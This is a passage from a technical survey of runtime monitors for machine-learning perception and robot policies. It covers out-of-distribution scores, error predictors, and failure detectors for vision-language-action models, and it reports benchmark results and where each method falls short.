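$$H = -\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=0}^{255} p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

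which is 0 for a uniformly grey image and 1 when all 256 values are equally common. For the fourth number, a filter responds to sharp changes in brightness, and the software counts the share of pixels where the response is at least 25 on a scale of 0 to 255. These pixels are the edges.

For each property, engineers fit a beta distribution to the values in the training images. This is a flexible curve on the interval from 0 to 1, with density proportional to $v^{a-1}(1-v)^{b-1}$. The monitor rejects an image if any of its values lies in the extreme tails, for example the outermost 1%.

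On the last flight, Torens and colleagues stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy stayed much the same, but the share of edge pixels never exceeded 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 on the other flights. A single threshold on this share would have separated the taped flight from the others perfectly. The method can therefore work, but one flight with strong blur doesn't show how small a defect it can detect.

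Checking each property separately can miss an odd combination. Torens and colleagues therefore also use the Mahalanobis distance, which has the same form as the test on a Kalman filter's residual. For a vector of properties $v$ with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, its square is

$$M = (v-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu).$$

Suppose entropy and edges, measured in standard deviations from their means, have a correlation of 0.8, because busy images tend to have more of both. Then

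$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \frac{a^2 + b^2 - 1.6\,ab}{0.36},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the deviations in entropy and edges. An image of a crowded car park has $a=2$ and $b=2$, which gives $M = 1.6/0.36 = 4.4$. A blurred image of the same car park has $a=2$ and $b=-2$, which gives $M = 14.4/0.36 = 40$. Both are equally far from the mean in the ordinary sense, and neither property is beyond the outermost 1% of a Gaussian, which begins at 2.33 standard deviations. But with the same 1% threshold as in the Kalman filter test, 9.21, the monitor accepts the first image and rejects the second.

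Dario and colleagues applied the version with separate limits to 2,212 synthetic runway images, then to corrupted copies of them. Adding their figures for correctly and wrongly rejected images gives the share that the monitor rejected:

| Corruption | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 81% | 98% | 100% |
| Defocus blur | 34% | 100% | 100% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 20% | 19% | 72% |
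| Fog | 40% | 79% | 95% |
| Gaussian noise | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The monitor also rejected 19% of the uncorrupted images. Compared with that baseline, it did not react to mild or medium frosted-glass blur at all, although the medium level nearly doubled the runway detector's error rate. The 19% is surprisingly high, because cutting off 1% at both ends of four properties should reject at most 8% of images that resemble the training data. Some of the test images came from outside the approach cone, and the training images showed only 22 runways, none of which appeared in the test. Images of new airfields may have fallen outside the monitor's limits.

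Cima and colleagues explain why simple image properties, such as brightness and entropy, can't be enough to detect inputs unlike the training data. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, and any test on so many dimensions needs to reduce them first. If the distribution of the reduced values differs from that of the training data, so does the distribution of the images. But two very different sets of images can have the same brightness and entropy. A dog on the runway, for example, changes neither by much. Measuring the properties separately in each part of the image helps with local problems such as glare. Normalizing the image doesn't help, because it gives a dark picture an ordinary average brightness without restoring the lost detail.

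### Scores from inside the network

Before its last layer, a typical classifier reduces each image to a more informative summary, a feature vector $h$ with a few hundred numbers. The last layer computes the class scores $z_k$ from $h$. Most OOD detectors use $h$, the class scores, or both.

The energy score uses only the class scores:

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between class scores, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same confidence, 67%, as scores of 12, 11 and 10. Their energies (the negative logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the scores) are −2.4 and −12.4. An unfamiliar image often produces low scores for every class, which gives it a higher energy. However, adding the same constant to every score leaves the usual training loss unchanged, so ordinary training does not force familiar images to have low energy.

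The Mahalanobis score asks how far the features are from the nearest class. Engineers compute the mean $\mu_k$ of the training features for each class and one covariance $\Sigma$ for all of them, and the score is

$$M(x) = \min_k\, (h-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_k).$$

This is the car-park calculation with more dimensions and several centres. It assumes that each class forms an ellipsoid of the same shape, which may not be true of real features. The covariance matrix of 512 features also has 131,328 distinct entries, too many to estimate well from a few thousand images.

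Nearest-neighbour detection drops the assumption about shape. It scales every feature vector to length 1 and stores the training vectors. The score of a new image is the distance to its $k$-th nearest stored vector:

$$D_k(x) = \left\lVert \frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert} - \frac{h_{(k)}}{\lVert h_{(k)}\rVert} \right\rVert.$$

With $k=1$, one mislabelled or freakish training image could make a strange input look familiar. A larger $k$ requires several similar training images.

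Virtual-logit matching (ViM) combines features with class scores. The training features usually vary mainly in some directions and very little in the rest. ViM finds the main directions and measures the length of the part of $h$ that lies outside them, $\lVert h^{\perp}\rVert$. It then treats this length as the score of an extra class, "none of the above":

$$z_0 = \alpha \lVert h^{\perp}\rVert, \qquad V(x) = \frac{e^{z_0}}{e^{z_0} + \sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

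Engineers choose $\alpha$ so that, across the training images, the virtual score $z_0$ is on average as large as the highest class score. If an image has class scores of 6, 3 and 0 and a virtual score of 6, $V$ is 49%, which is normal. If the virtual score is 9 instead, $V$ rises to 95%, even though the network's confidence in its first class is unchanged.

All four scores need little computation compared with the network. An 18-layer residual network, a common small classifier, uses about 1.8 billion multiplications per image and has 512 features. The estimates below assume ten classes, 32-bit numbers and 6,410 training images, the number Dario and colleagues used for their runway detector.

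| Score | Extra memory | Extra multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | almost none | almost none |
| Mahalanobis | 1 MB | 0.27 million |
| Nearest neighbours | 13 MB | 3.3 million |
| Virtual-logit matching | up to 1 MB | up to 0.26 million |

Nearest-neighbour detection needs more memory and computation as the training set grows. For 1.2 million images, it needs 2.5 GB and 600 million multiplications, so designers store only a sample of the vectors or use an approximate search.

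The features have the same weakness as brightness and entropy, because a network keeps only information that helps with its task. If it learned to recognize runways by their painted markings, a runway covered in debris might produce ordinary features. Dario and colleagues also object to calling monitors based on features or class scores "OOD monitors", because engineers can't tell from an alarm whether the input is unusual or the model has misinterpreted a normal one. They call these out-of-model-scope monitors and reserve "OOD monitor" for checks on the input alone. Most of the literature does not follow this usage, but the distinction is useful after an alarm, when someone has to decide whether to clean the lens or retrain the network.

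### Reconstruction errors and density models

An autoencoder checks the input without using the monitored network. Its encoder $g$ compresses an image into a short code, and its decoder $d$ tries to rebuild the image from the code. Engineers train both on familiar images and use the reconstruction error as the score:

$$R(x) = \lVert x - d(g(x)) \rVert^2.$$

An autoencoder trained on clear approaches should reconstruct a dog on the runway poorly. However, it may reconstruct a bank of fog well, because smooth areas are easy to compress, and do worse on a familiar but detailed town. It also has to run as a second network on every image, so it usually needs much more computation than the feature-based scores. Cima and colleagues mention an automatic taxiing system that uses a related network to detect unfamiliar images. Its designers did not rely on that network to enforce safety because they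 did not consider it a trusted component.

A density model estimates the probability density $p(x)$ of an entire image, and a monitor can reject images with a low density. In 2018, researchers at DeepMind found that this method can fail badly. Models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of photograph they had been trained on.

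A simple case shows how this can happen. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose each value varies independently around mid-grey with a standard deviation of 1. Then

$$\ln p(x) = \text{constant} - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2,$$

where $x$ is the deviation from mid-grey. A plain grey image has $\lVert x\rVert^2 = 0$ and therefore the highest density of all. For images actually drawn from this distribution, $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is close to 3,072, and its standard deviation is only about 78. The grey image is about $e^{1536}$ times denser than a typical one, yet it would practically never occur. Density measures probability per unit of volume, and there is far more volume away from the centre. House numbers are smoother and have less contrast than animals, so they lie closer to the centre, like the grey image.

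One response was to reject images whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is too low. This typicality test rejects the grey image, because its $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is 39 standard deviations below normal, but it accepts any strange image with the right amount of contrast. Other researchers corrected for simplicity. They compressed each image into a lossless file of $L(x)$ bits and used

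$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x),$$

so that a smooth image no longer looks familiar merely because it is easy to describe. A third correction divides the density by that of a second model, trained on distorted images, which captures general background and texture but less of the content. Likelihood regret adjusts part of the model to fit the new image and measures how much the fit improves. This takes many optimization steps per image, which makes it hard to use in real time. Each correction helps with some combinations of familiar and unfamiliar images, but none makes high density a dependable sign of familiarity.

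### Comparing a window of inputs

Conditions can change without making any single image look extreme. If an aircraft's images are all slightly darker than average, each one could still resemble an ordinary evening image from the training set. *SafeML* (2020) therefore collects a buffer of recent inputs and compares their distribution with that of the training data.

One of its measures is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. For a property such as brightness, $F_{\text{train}}(v)$ is the share of training images with a value of at most $v$, and $F_{\text{window}}(v)$ is the same share in the buffer. The distance is the largest gap between them:

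$$D = \max_v \,\bigl|F_{\text{train}}(v) - F_{\text{window}}(v)\bigr|.$$

Suppose half the training images have a brightness below 0.45, but 80 of the last 100 images do. If this is the largest gap between the two distributions, $D$ is 0.30. If the images were independent, chance alone would produce a gap above about 0.13 only 5% of the time, so the conditions have probably changed. With a buffer of ten images, the 5% limit rises to about 0.41, and a gap of 0.30 would not be enough to detect a change. The network on Torens and colleagues' drone processes at most 15 images per second, so collecting 100 takes almost seven seconds. Successive video images are also far from independent, so a reliable decision takes longer.

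*SafeML* also tries other distances. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, and the Anderson–Darling distance gives more weight to the tails. The method compares the distributions for each class and converts the result into an estimate of the classifier's accuracy. The system continues if the difference is small, and uses an alternative or alerts a person if it is large. Because inputs have no labels during operation, the system has to sort them into classes using the predictions of the classifier it is checking.

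The accuracy estimates were best for classifiers that performed well. On an artificial problem with two classes, a random forest had a minimum accuracy of 99.6%, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov estimate was 93%. A linear classifier that could not solve the problem had a minimum accuracy of only 51%, but the five distances of this type gave estimates from 76% to 99%. Such overestimates are the dangerous kind of error for a safety monitor. *SafeML* also used records of simulated network attacks. On one day's data, the Kuiper and Wasserstein distances tracked changes in accuracy best, but the experiment split that day's records at random, so it did not test how the distances perform when conditions change.

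### Results on benchmarks and on driving data

Researchers have proposed many detection scores, and *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares nearly 40 methods under common rules. Some earlier studies had tuned their methods on the same images they used for the final test, which makes results look better than they are. In the previous version of the benchmark, some methods could also train on the same classes of unfamiliar images they were later tested on. Version 1.5 keeps the unfamiliar images used for training and tuning separate from those used for the final test.

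Under one definition, a distribution is unfamiliar if it puts almost all its probability in regions where the training distribution has practically none. Pictures of cars, for example, are unfamiliar to a classifier of animals. For each training set, one benchmark has a "near" group of unfamiliar images and a "far" group that is easier to detect. For a classifier of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the near group contains other objects, such as bottles and apples, and the far group contains handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery.

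No method performed best on every dataset. Performance often differed greatly between the near and far groups, but for the largest training set, which has 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues formed the groups according to how well detectors did on them, so a gap there was inevitable. Recent methods still perform poorly on near images. When set to detect 95% of them, one method that trains on examples of unfamiliar images gives false alarms on about 34% of familiar images, averaged over three training sets. The best method that doesn't need such examples gives false alarms on about 45%. The 34% figure may be too optimistic, because training on examples favours the kinds of unfamiliar image used in training.

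A larger difficulty is that the inputs the benchmark counts as unfamiliar may not be the ones a safety monitor should reject. The standard test counts only new classes. Zhang and colleagues' "full-spectrum" test adds altered images of known classes, such as a blurred dog, which a detector is supposed to accept because the correct label still exists. This test was a significant challenge for all the methods. Hodge and colleagues, who write about safety, instead count blur and fog among the changes that an OOD detector should identify. A monitor that rejects every image of a foggy runway would do badly on the full-spectrum test, but it may be what an aircraft needs if its network was never tested in fog. A high benchmark ranking is therefore weak evidence of how well a monitor will handle degraded images.

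Results on driving data are harder to compare. Schotschneider and colleagues survey a monitor for depth estimation that combines a variational autoencoder with two other scores to detect fog and rain in simulated and recorded drives. Many of the other monitors in their survey used small standard images, such as handwritten digits or cropped traffic signs. They conclude that input checks work for obvious anomalies but are less reliable for subtler problems, such as rare environmental conditions. The flight tests with tape and the corrupted runway images fit that conclusion, since the monitor caught heavy blur and noise easily but missed milder blur.

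### From whole images to objects

One unfamiliar animal in a street scene with twenty familiar cars may hardly change a score for the whole image, so object detectors need a score for each bounding box. Engineers can compute the energy or Mahalanobis score from the features of each detected object, but Dario and colleagues found that few methods were designed for object detection from the start.

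VOS, an early method, creates artificial examples of unfamiliar objects, so engineers don't have to collect pictures of everything that might appear on a road. During training, it fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and draws artificial feature vectors from the Gaussian's low-probability outer edge. It then trains the detector to give these vectors a different energy from real objects. The artificial examples surround the known classes, but a real unfamiliar object may produce features somewhere else.

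Another approach, box abstraction, records the range of feature values for familiar objects and flags anything outside it. Schotschneider and colleagues tested a version on two sets of driving images and report strong results with very little extra computation.

Like confidence scores, these methods cover only the objects that the detector boxes. Ordinary training treats everything unlabeled as background, so the detector may not draw a box around a mattress on the road. One remedy is to score every part of the image, but this requires more computation and raises more alarms about harmless background.

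### Asking language models about strange scenes

A scene can be unusual even when every object in it is familiar. For example, a self-driving car may brake on a motorway because it mistakes traffic lights carried by a lorry for working signals. From 2024 to 2026, researchers increasingly tried using language models and vision-language models to detect such scenes, because these models have learned from text and pictures how objects usually occur together.

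The faster approach uses a model such as CLIP, which converts images and short texts into vectors that are similar when the text fits the image. Engineers prepare texts for the known classes and a long list of other things. For an image vector $v$ and text vectors $t_j$, the score is the share of the total that goes to the other texts:

$$U(x) = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{other}} e^{\cos(v,t_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{j \in \text{known}} e^{\cos(v,t_j)/\tau} + \sum_{j \in \text{other}} e^{\cos(v,t_j)/\tau}}.$$

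If "a runway" has a cosine similarity of 0.28 to the image, "a road" has 0.25 and $\tau$ is 0.01, then $U$ is about 5%. If the two similarities are swapped, $U$ is 95%. The system can store the text vectors in advance, so it needs only one pass through the image model. But such a model has trained on many kinds of pictures that the on-board network has never seen, so even if it recognizes a snow-covered runway, the on-board network may not.

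In the slower approach, a model describes what is unusual and what the vehicle should do. It generates its answer one word or word fragment at a time, and for each one the computer must read nearly all the model's weights from memory. A model with 7 billion weights stored in 4 bits each occupies 3.5 GB. The Jetson AGX Orin, the type of computer on Torens and colleagues' drone, can read about 205 GB per second, so each fragment takes at least 17 milliseconds and an answer of 50 fragments takes at least 0.85 seconds. A car at 20 metres per second travels 17 metres in that time, not counting image processing. A larger model in a data centre may answer faster, but then the car depends on a radio connection.

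In 2024, researchers at Stanford University and Nvidia combined a fast check with a slow one. The fast stage uses a small language model to convert a description of the scene into a vector, then compares it with vectors from earlier, normal scenes, much like the nearest-neighbour score. A large model assesses whether the scene is dangerous and which fallback to choose only if the scene looks unusual. Until the large model produces an answer, the planner restricts the vehicle to movements that keep the fallback options available. In the researchers' tests, the fast stage detected anomalies better than querying large models directly, even when it used fairly small language models. The fast stage depends on an accurate description, so if the perception network misses a mattress on an otherwise empty road, the check will treat the road as empty.

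## Predicting the model's errors directly

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would make mistakes as a safety monitor. In the ten-image runway example, it would reject the images with snow and low sun, which the network handled correctly, and accept the clear image in which the network misplaced the runway. Guérin and colleagues therefore argue that a monitor should reject the inputs that the model it monitors gets wrong, whether or not they are familiar, and accept the rest.

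The argument gets stronger as models get better at handling new situations. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) cites success rates of 30% to 60% for general-purpose robot models on tasks outside their training. A monitor that rejected every new task would prevent the failures but also the successes, which are the reason for building a general-purpose model.

The drawback is that engineers need labelled examples of this model's errors, and they have to refit the monitor whenever they retrain the model.

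### Boxes around correct detections

Box abstraction, which Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling proposed in 2019, flags a network's internal features when their values fall outside a recorded range. To predict errors with it, engineers record each feature's smallest and largest values using only the labelled images that the network gets right.

Suppose a runway detector has only two features, $h_1$ and $h_2$. Its correct detections form two groups, one from distant runways and one from close ones:

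| Group | Range of $h_1$ | Range of $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Distant | 1 to 3 | 1 to 2 |
| Close | 6 to 8 | 5 to 7 |

A single box around both groups runs from 1 to 8 in $h_1$ and from 1 to 7 in $h_2$. It would accept a new detection at (2, 6), although no correct detection had similar features. Engineers therefore sort the features into clusters first and draw a box around each cluster. The two small boxes together cover an area of 6 instead of 42, and (2, 6) lies outside both.

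Boxes that fit too tightly cause false alarms. With $n$ correct detections, the chance that a similar new one falls outside the recorded range of a given feature is $2/(n+1)$. For 5,000 detections that is 0.04%, but with 512 independent features, about 19% of ordinary detections would fall outside at least one range. Real features are correlated, which lowers this figure, and engineers also enlarge each box by a margin. The check needs only two comparisons per feature, so it is fast and easy to verify.

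A monitor built only from correct detections can reject unfamiliar inputs that the network handles well when their features lie outside every box. Engineers can reduce this problem by also drawing boxes around wrong detections. A new detection that falls only in a "wrong" box is a clear reason for an alarm, while one that falls in both kinds of box is ambiguous.

### Training a second network to find errors

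Engineers can also train a second network to predict the first one's errors. They run the first network on labelled images, mark each answer as right or wrong, and train the second network to predict the mark from the image or from the first network's features. In 2016, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used this approach to predict when the vision system of a drone flying through a forest would fail.

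A right-or-wrong mark contains little information, so Corbière, Thome and colleagues proposed a finer target in 2019: the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. Suppose a classifier assigns 0.80 to runway, 0.15 to road and 0.05 to river, and the strip is a road. Its confidence is 0.80, but the target is 0.15. With $K$ classes, the answer is right if the target is above $1/2$, because no other class can have a higher probability, and wrong if the target is below $1/K$. The correct class is unknown during operation, so the second network estimates the target from the features.

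The second network must be trained on errors the first network made on images outside its own training set. A large network may classify almost all its training images correctly, which leaves almost no errors to learn from. Even 10,000 held-out images contain only 500 errors if the error rate is 5%, and those may include few examples of the rarest and most dangerous kinds. If the second network uses the first one's features, it also cannot detect a problem that does not affect those features.

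### Checking the size, position and flicker of detected objects

A monitor can catch some errors by checking the model's outputs alone, such as a detected car floating above the horizon or a pedestrian who appears to be four metres tall. These checks require only some knowledge of geometry and motion, so they can be built without examples of failure.

For a camera with a focal length of $F$ pixels, an object of width $W$ at distance $Z$ appears about $FW/Z$ pixels wide. If $F$ is 2,000, a runway 45 metres wide should be about 64 pixels wide from 1,400 metres away. If the camera takes ten images per second, an aircraft flying at 70 metres per second gets 7 metres closer between images, so the runway should look about 0.3 pixels wider each time. A jump from 64 to 80 pixels would mean that the aircraft had moved 275 metres in a tenth of a second, so the monitor can reject the box.

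Flicker is a similar sign. If a detector finds a car in the middle of the road in images 1, 2, 3 and 5 but not in image 4, it has probably missed the car in image 4, since a car would not disappear for a tenth of a second and then return. This check can reveal missed objects, which cannot be scored because the detector draws no box around them. In 2020, Stanford University researchers called such rules model assertions and showed that these rules can catch errors the model makes with high confidence.

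However, the checks catch only errors that produce an inconsistency. If the network mistakes a straight road for the runway in every image, the box may still grow smoothly and have a plausible size. Similarly, if a detector misses the car in every frame, its output will not flicker.

### When failure unfolds over a whole task

A classifier is right or wrong on each image, but a robot folding a towel can fail gradually. Many recent robots use a policy, a network that computes the robot's next movements from camera images and joint positions. Engineers train it to imitate human demonstrations. A generative policy starts from random numbers and refines them into a short sequence of movements, so it can respond to the same scene in different ways. The robot carries out part of the sequence, then computes a new one. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a policy that also takes a written instruction,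 such as "put the cup in the box".

People can easily label a finished attempt as a success or a failure, but they may struggle to say when a failed attempt went wrong. The monitor has to score every step, and a single high score stops the robot, which makes the threshold harder to set. If each step of a successful attempt had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the steps were independent, an attempt with 50 steps would raise at least one false alarm with probability $1-0.95^{50}$, or about 92%.

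The usual solution extends the conformal procedure from single scores to whole attempts. Engineers collect successful attempts and compute a threshold that changes with the step $t$:

$$\delta_t = \mu_t + h_t.$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average score at that step, and $h_t$ is a margin wide enough that a new successful attempt stays below the threshold at every step with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The threshold limits false alarms only if the new attempt resembles those used for calibration, and it does not guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch.

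### Learning from successful attempts

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, argue that failures are too varied to collect in advance. For example, one policy for putting a square on a peg sometimes dropped it early, sometimes late, and sometimes left it tilted in one of several ways. Their method, FAIL-Detect, therefore learns only from successes. Its best-performing score uses a network that transforms observations from successful attempts into Gaussian noise $z$. The score is $\lVert z\rVert^2$, because an unfamiliar observation usually produces a $z$ too large to be ordinary noise. The threshold is the band just described.

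The tests covered four simulated tasks and two tasks on a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. Xu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures that trigger an alarm and the share of successes that do not. It averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures use the best of several scores for each case, so a designer who had to choose one score in advance would probably do somewhat worse. On average, the fastest alarms came before a successful attempt would have finished. Computing the score took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for an earlier method that samples 256 movement sequences.

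FAIL-Detect is still a form of novelty detection, with successful attempts as the reference. When the real robot faced a crumpled towel next to an unfamiliar spatula, or a towel of a new colour, most of the scores tested did worse with a threshold calibrated in ordinary conditions. Some flagged almost every attempt, including successes, though Xu and colleagues suggest that some of those successes were so slow and jerky that they perhaps deserved an alarm. Recalibrating with successful attempts from the new conditions helped, but a robot in an unexpected situation has none. *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) uses a simpler score of the same type, the Mahalanobis distance of a VLA model's internal state from its states in normal operation. The robot can pause when the distance is too large.

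In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) present FIPER, a method that aims to avoid alarms about harmless novelty. It also learns only from successes, but it raises an alarm only when two signs of trouble appear together. The first is unfamiliar observations. To detect them, FIPER uses a network with random weights and a second network trained to reproduce its outputs on successful attempts. The two networks' outputs should match on familiar scenes and differ on new ones.

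The second sign is uncertainty about what to do, which FIPER measures by sampling several movement sequences and computing their entropy. Variance would be misleading here. Suppose a robot must pass an obstacle, and five of ten samples go 9 centimetres to the left while the other five go 9 centimetres to the right. The standard deviation is 9 centimetres, although the robot has two clear options. If the ten samples are instead spread evenly between these positions, the standard deviation falls to 5.7 centimetres, even though the samples follow no clear plan and some hit the obstacle. With bins 2 centimetres wide, the entropy rises from 1 bit in the first case to 3.3 bits in the second, which correctly reflects the greater uncertainty.

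FIPER adds up each score over recent steps and raises an alarm only if both sums are too high. The tests used three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. The results depended heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold | Failures caught | Successes stopped | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate limit for each step | 91% | 35% | 30% of the time limit |
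| Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% of the time limit |
| One constant conformal limit | 59% | 13% | 45% of the time limit |

Römer and colleagues take their main result, a balanced accuracy of 78%, from the first row. Their guarantee on false alarms does not cover that row's threshold, which limits alarms at each step instead of over the whole attempt. The conformal band has the same balanced accuracy and fewer false alarms, but it warns later. Its false-alarm rate of 16% is still well above the targets of 1% to 10% used in the tests. One likely reason is that the tests included successes in altered conditions, which the guarantee does not cover either. The real tasks also had only ten successful attempts for calibration, too few for conformal prediction to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/11, or about 9%.

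### Learning from failed attempts

Gu and colleagues include failures in the training data. (Their method, SAFE, is unrelated to a 2023 method of the same name for detecting unfamiliar objects in images.) They found that a VLA model's internal features tend to move into the same region when an attempt is failing, even across different tasks. A small network $g$ can therefore learn to recognize that region from the features $e_\tau$ at each step $\tau$. In the simpler of two versions, the failure score is

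$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\bigl(g(e_\tau)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training requires only one label for each attempt, success or failure. The threshold is again a conformal band, calibrated on successful attempts at tasks seen in training.

The tests used three VLA models in simulation and one of them on a real robot arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 real tasks. The two versions of SAFE had average AUROCs across the simulations of 0.81 and 0.82 on seen tasks, and 0.78 and 0.77 on unseen ones. The best alternative on unseen tasks, a nearest-neighbour distance that also used failed attempts, reached 0.74. SAFE adds less than a millisecond per step. Gu and colleagues report that its alarms can come early in an attempt, potentially before a person would say that the attempt had failed.

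The AUROC may be somewhat inflated. A summed score grows with time, and failed attempts often last longer than successful ones because the robot keeps trying. Römer and colleagues found that another method with accumulating scores recognized failures mainly by their length. But the second version of SAFE does not sum its scores and did almost as well, so length probably doesn't fully explain the result.

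Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, address the problem of altered conditions. They place extra objects in the scene or reword the instruction, let the robot try again, and add these attempts to SAFE's training and calibration data. Their measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures caught. They average it over a range of thresholds and compare the monitors with a rule that always predicts failure:

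| Model on a real robot arm | SAFE | SAFECAST | Always predict failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST improves on SAFE for both models, but with π0 its F1 score is below that of always predicting failure at every threshold tested. This comparison is a little unfair, since F1 doesn't count successful attempts that are correctly allowed to continue, and a robot that always predicted failure would never do anything. Still, both monitors missed many of π0's failures. Rajaprakash and colleagues also found that, in simulation, using every kind of alteration generally worked less well than using only extra objects and reworded instructions.

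### Monitoring the safety property itself

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that predicts whether the machine will break a stated safety rule, such as keeping its distance from obstacles, rather than whether the input is unfamiliar or the network's answer is wrong. An error that doesn't lead towards a collision therefore need not cause an alarm.

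The monitor predicts the machine's path over the next few moments and calculates by how much it will satisfy the rule. If a car must stay at least 0.3 metres from every obstacle and $d_t$ is its distance at time $t$, the result is

$$\rho = \min_t\,(d_t - 0.3).$$

A negative $\rho$ means the car breaks the rule. Suppose the predicted distances are 1.2, 0.9 and 0.7 metres, so $\rho$ is 0.4. If the prediction could be wrong by 0.5 metres, the true $\rho$ might be as low as −0.1, so the monitor raises an alarm.

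In unfamiliar conditions, the prediction errors may grow, and a fixed margin would then be too small. The monitor therefore adjusts the margin with adaptive conformal prediction. Soon after each prediction, the car can measure what its distance really was. The error level $\alpha_t$ used to set the margin then changes according to

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\gamma$ is a step size, and $e_t$ is 1 if the true value fell outside the margin and 0 if it did not. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.05, each miss lowers the level by 0.045, which widens the next margin, and each hit raises it by 0.005. Nine hits balance one miss, so the long-run error rate settles near 10% even if conditions change. Wide margins would cause many false alarms, so the monitor also keeps training its path predictor on new data.

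Lin and colleagues tested the method by predicting a small racing car's collisions with fixed obstacles and a race car's collisions with moving ones. They report that it detected most violations in time and that retraining limited the loss of precision. But the 10% is a long-run average, and the misses could cluster just after conditions change. The method also needs a property that the machine can measure soon after the prediction. A car can measure its distance to a wall, but if its sensors miss an obstacle, the calculated distance will be wrong both at the time of the prediction and afterwards.

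### Failures that the monitor has not seen

The main objection to monitors trained on failures is that they may detect only failures like those in their training data. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this, having tested several monitors on tasks absent from their training data. Its method also learns from failed attempts but corrects a weakness in SAFE, which treats every step of a failed attempt as a failure, including the normal steps before the mistake. Hide-and-Seek instead trains the monitor to make the highest score in a failed attempt exceed the highest score in a successful one. It then pushes scores down before their sharpest rise and up after it.

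The table shows balanced accuracy on seen tasks, then on unseen tasks. The density score comes from FAIL-Detect, and Park and colleagues adapted it to use failed attempts as well.

| Model and tasks | Density score | SAFE | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO simulation | 65.8% / 54.5% | 82.3% / 77.5% | 85.2% / 83.4% |
| π0, LIBERO simulation | 78.6% / 68.1% | 87.0% / 80.1% | 88.5% / 89.2% |
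| π0.5, VLABench simulation | 61.8% / 67.4% | 78.8% / 64.1% | 85.6% / 71.3% |
| π0.5, real robot with cubes | 69.9% / 66.0% | 99.2% / 79.7% | 96.6% / 91.4% |
| π0.5, real robot in a toy kitchen | 89.5% / 83.7% | 78.4% / 87.8% | 96.8% / 97.2% |

The objection is partly right. On the real robot with cubes, SAFE lost almost 20 percentage points from seen to unseen tasks, so its near-perfect result on seen tasks would have overstated its reliability. Hide-and-Seek kept most of its accuracy there but lost 14 points on VLABench. A nearest-neighbour distance reached 70.4% on the same unseen VLABench tasks, so the more elaborate training gained less than a point. In most of the other tests, the two monitors trained to recognize failure did much better than the density score, even on unseen tasks.

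A new task can also produce familiar kinds of failure. A robot that misses its grip on a cup fails in much the same way as one that misses its grip on a cube, and a monitor may well detect both. The tests therefore provide less evidence about failures with no counterpart in the training data, such as a gripper that slowly loses force.

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, avoid training on failures by making small random changes to the model's weights. Their monitor runs five versions of the model, one of them unchanged, and measures how much their movements differ. Over 12 kinds of altered simulation, its average AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.74 for a novelty score like FIPER's. The novelty score's AUROC ranged from 0.97 to 0.54, barely better than chance, depending on the condition. On a real robot that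 had learned to pick up a green cup and was then given a black one, the novelty score did better, at 0.95 against 0.86. Lee and Har still needed some failure data for the real robot, where they used ten failed attempts to choose the size of the weight changes. In simulation, their monitor's alarms came on average a little over halfway through the attempts.

A designer could run a monitor trained on failures alongside a novelty check and stop the robot when either raises an alarm. Römer and colleagues tested this stopping rule on FIPER's two signals. At its best threshold, the rule caught 93% of failures but also stopped 57% of successful attempts.

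## Limiting the system's actions whatever the model says

The monitors described so far try to detect when a model is wrong, and all of them miss some errors. Control engineers argue that a machine can be safe despite undetected errors if a simple, verified component can always keep it within safe limits. Safety then doesn't depend on knowing why a network produced a command or whether its input was familiar.

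Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that a part that limits the system's actions works the same way whatever is inside the network. Checking this part gets no harder as the network grows, and engineers don't have to repeat the check after retraining. They don't regard it as a substitute for a reasonably good network. If a car's network kept steering towards walls, the part might prevent every collision, but the car would spend most of its time braking.

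### An advanced controller and a simple one

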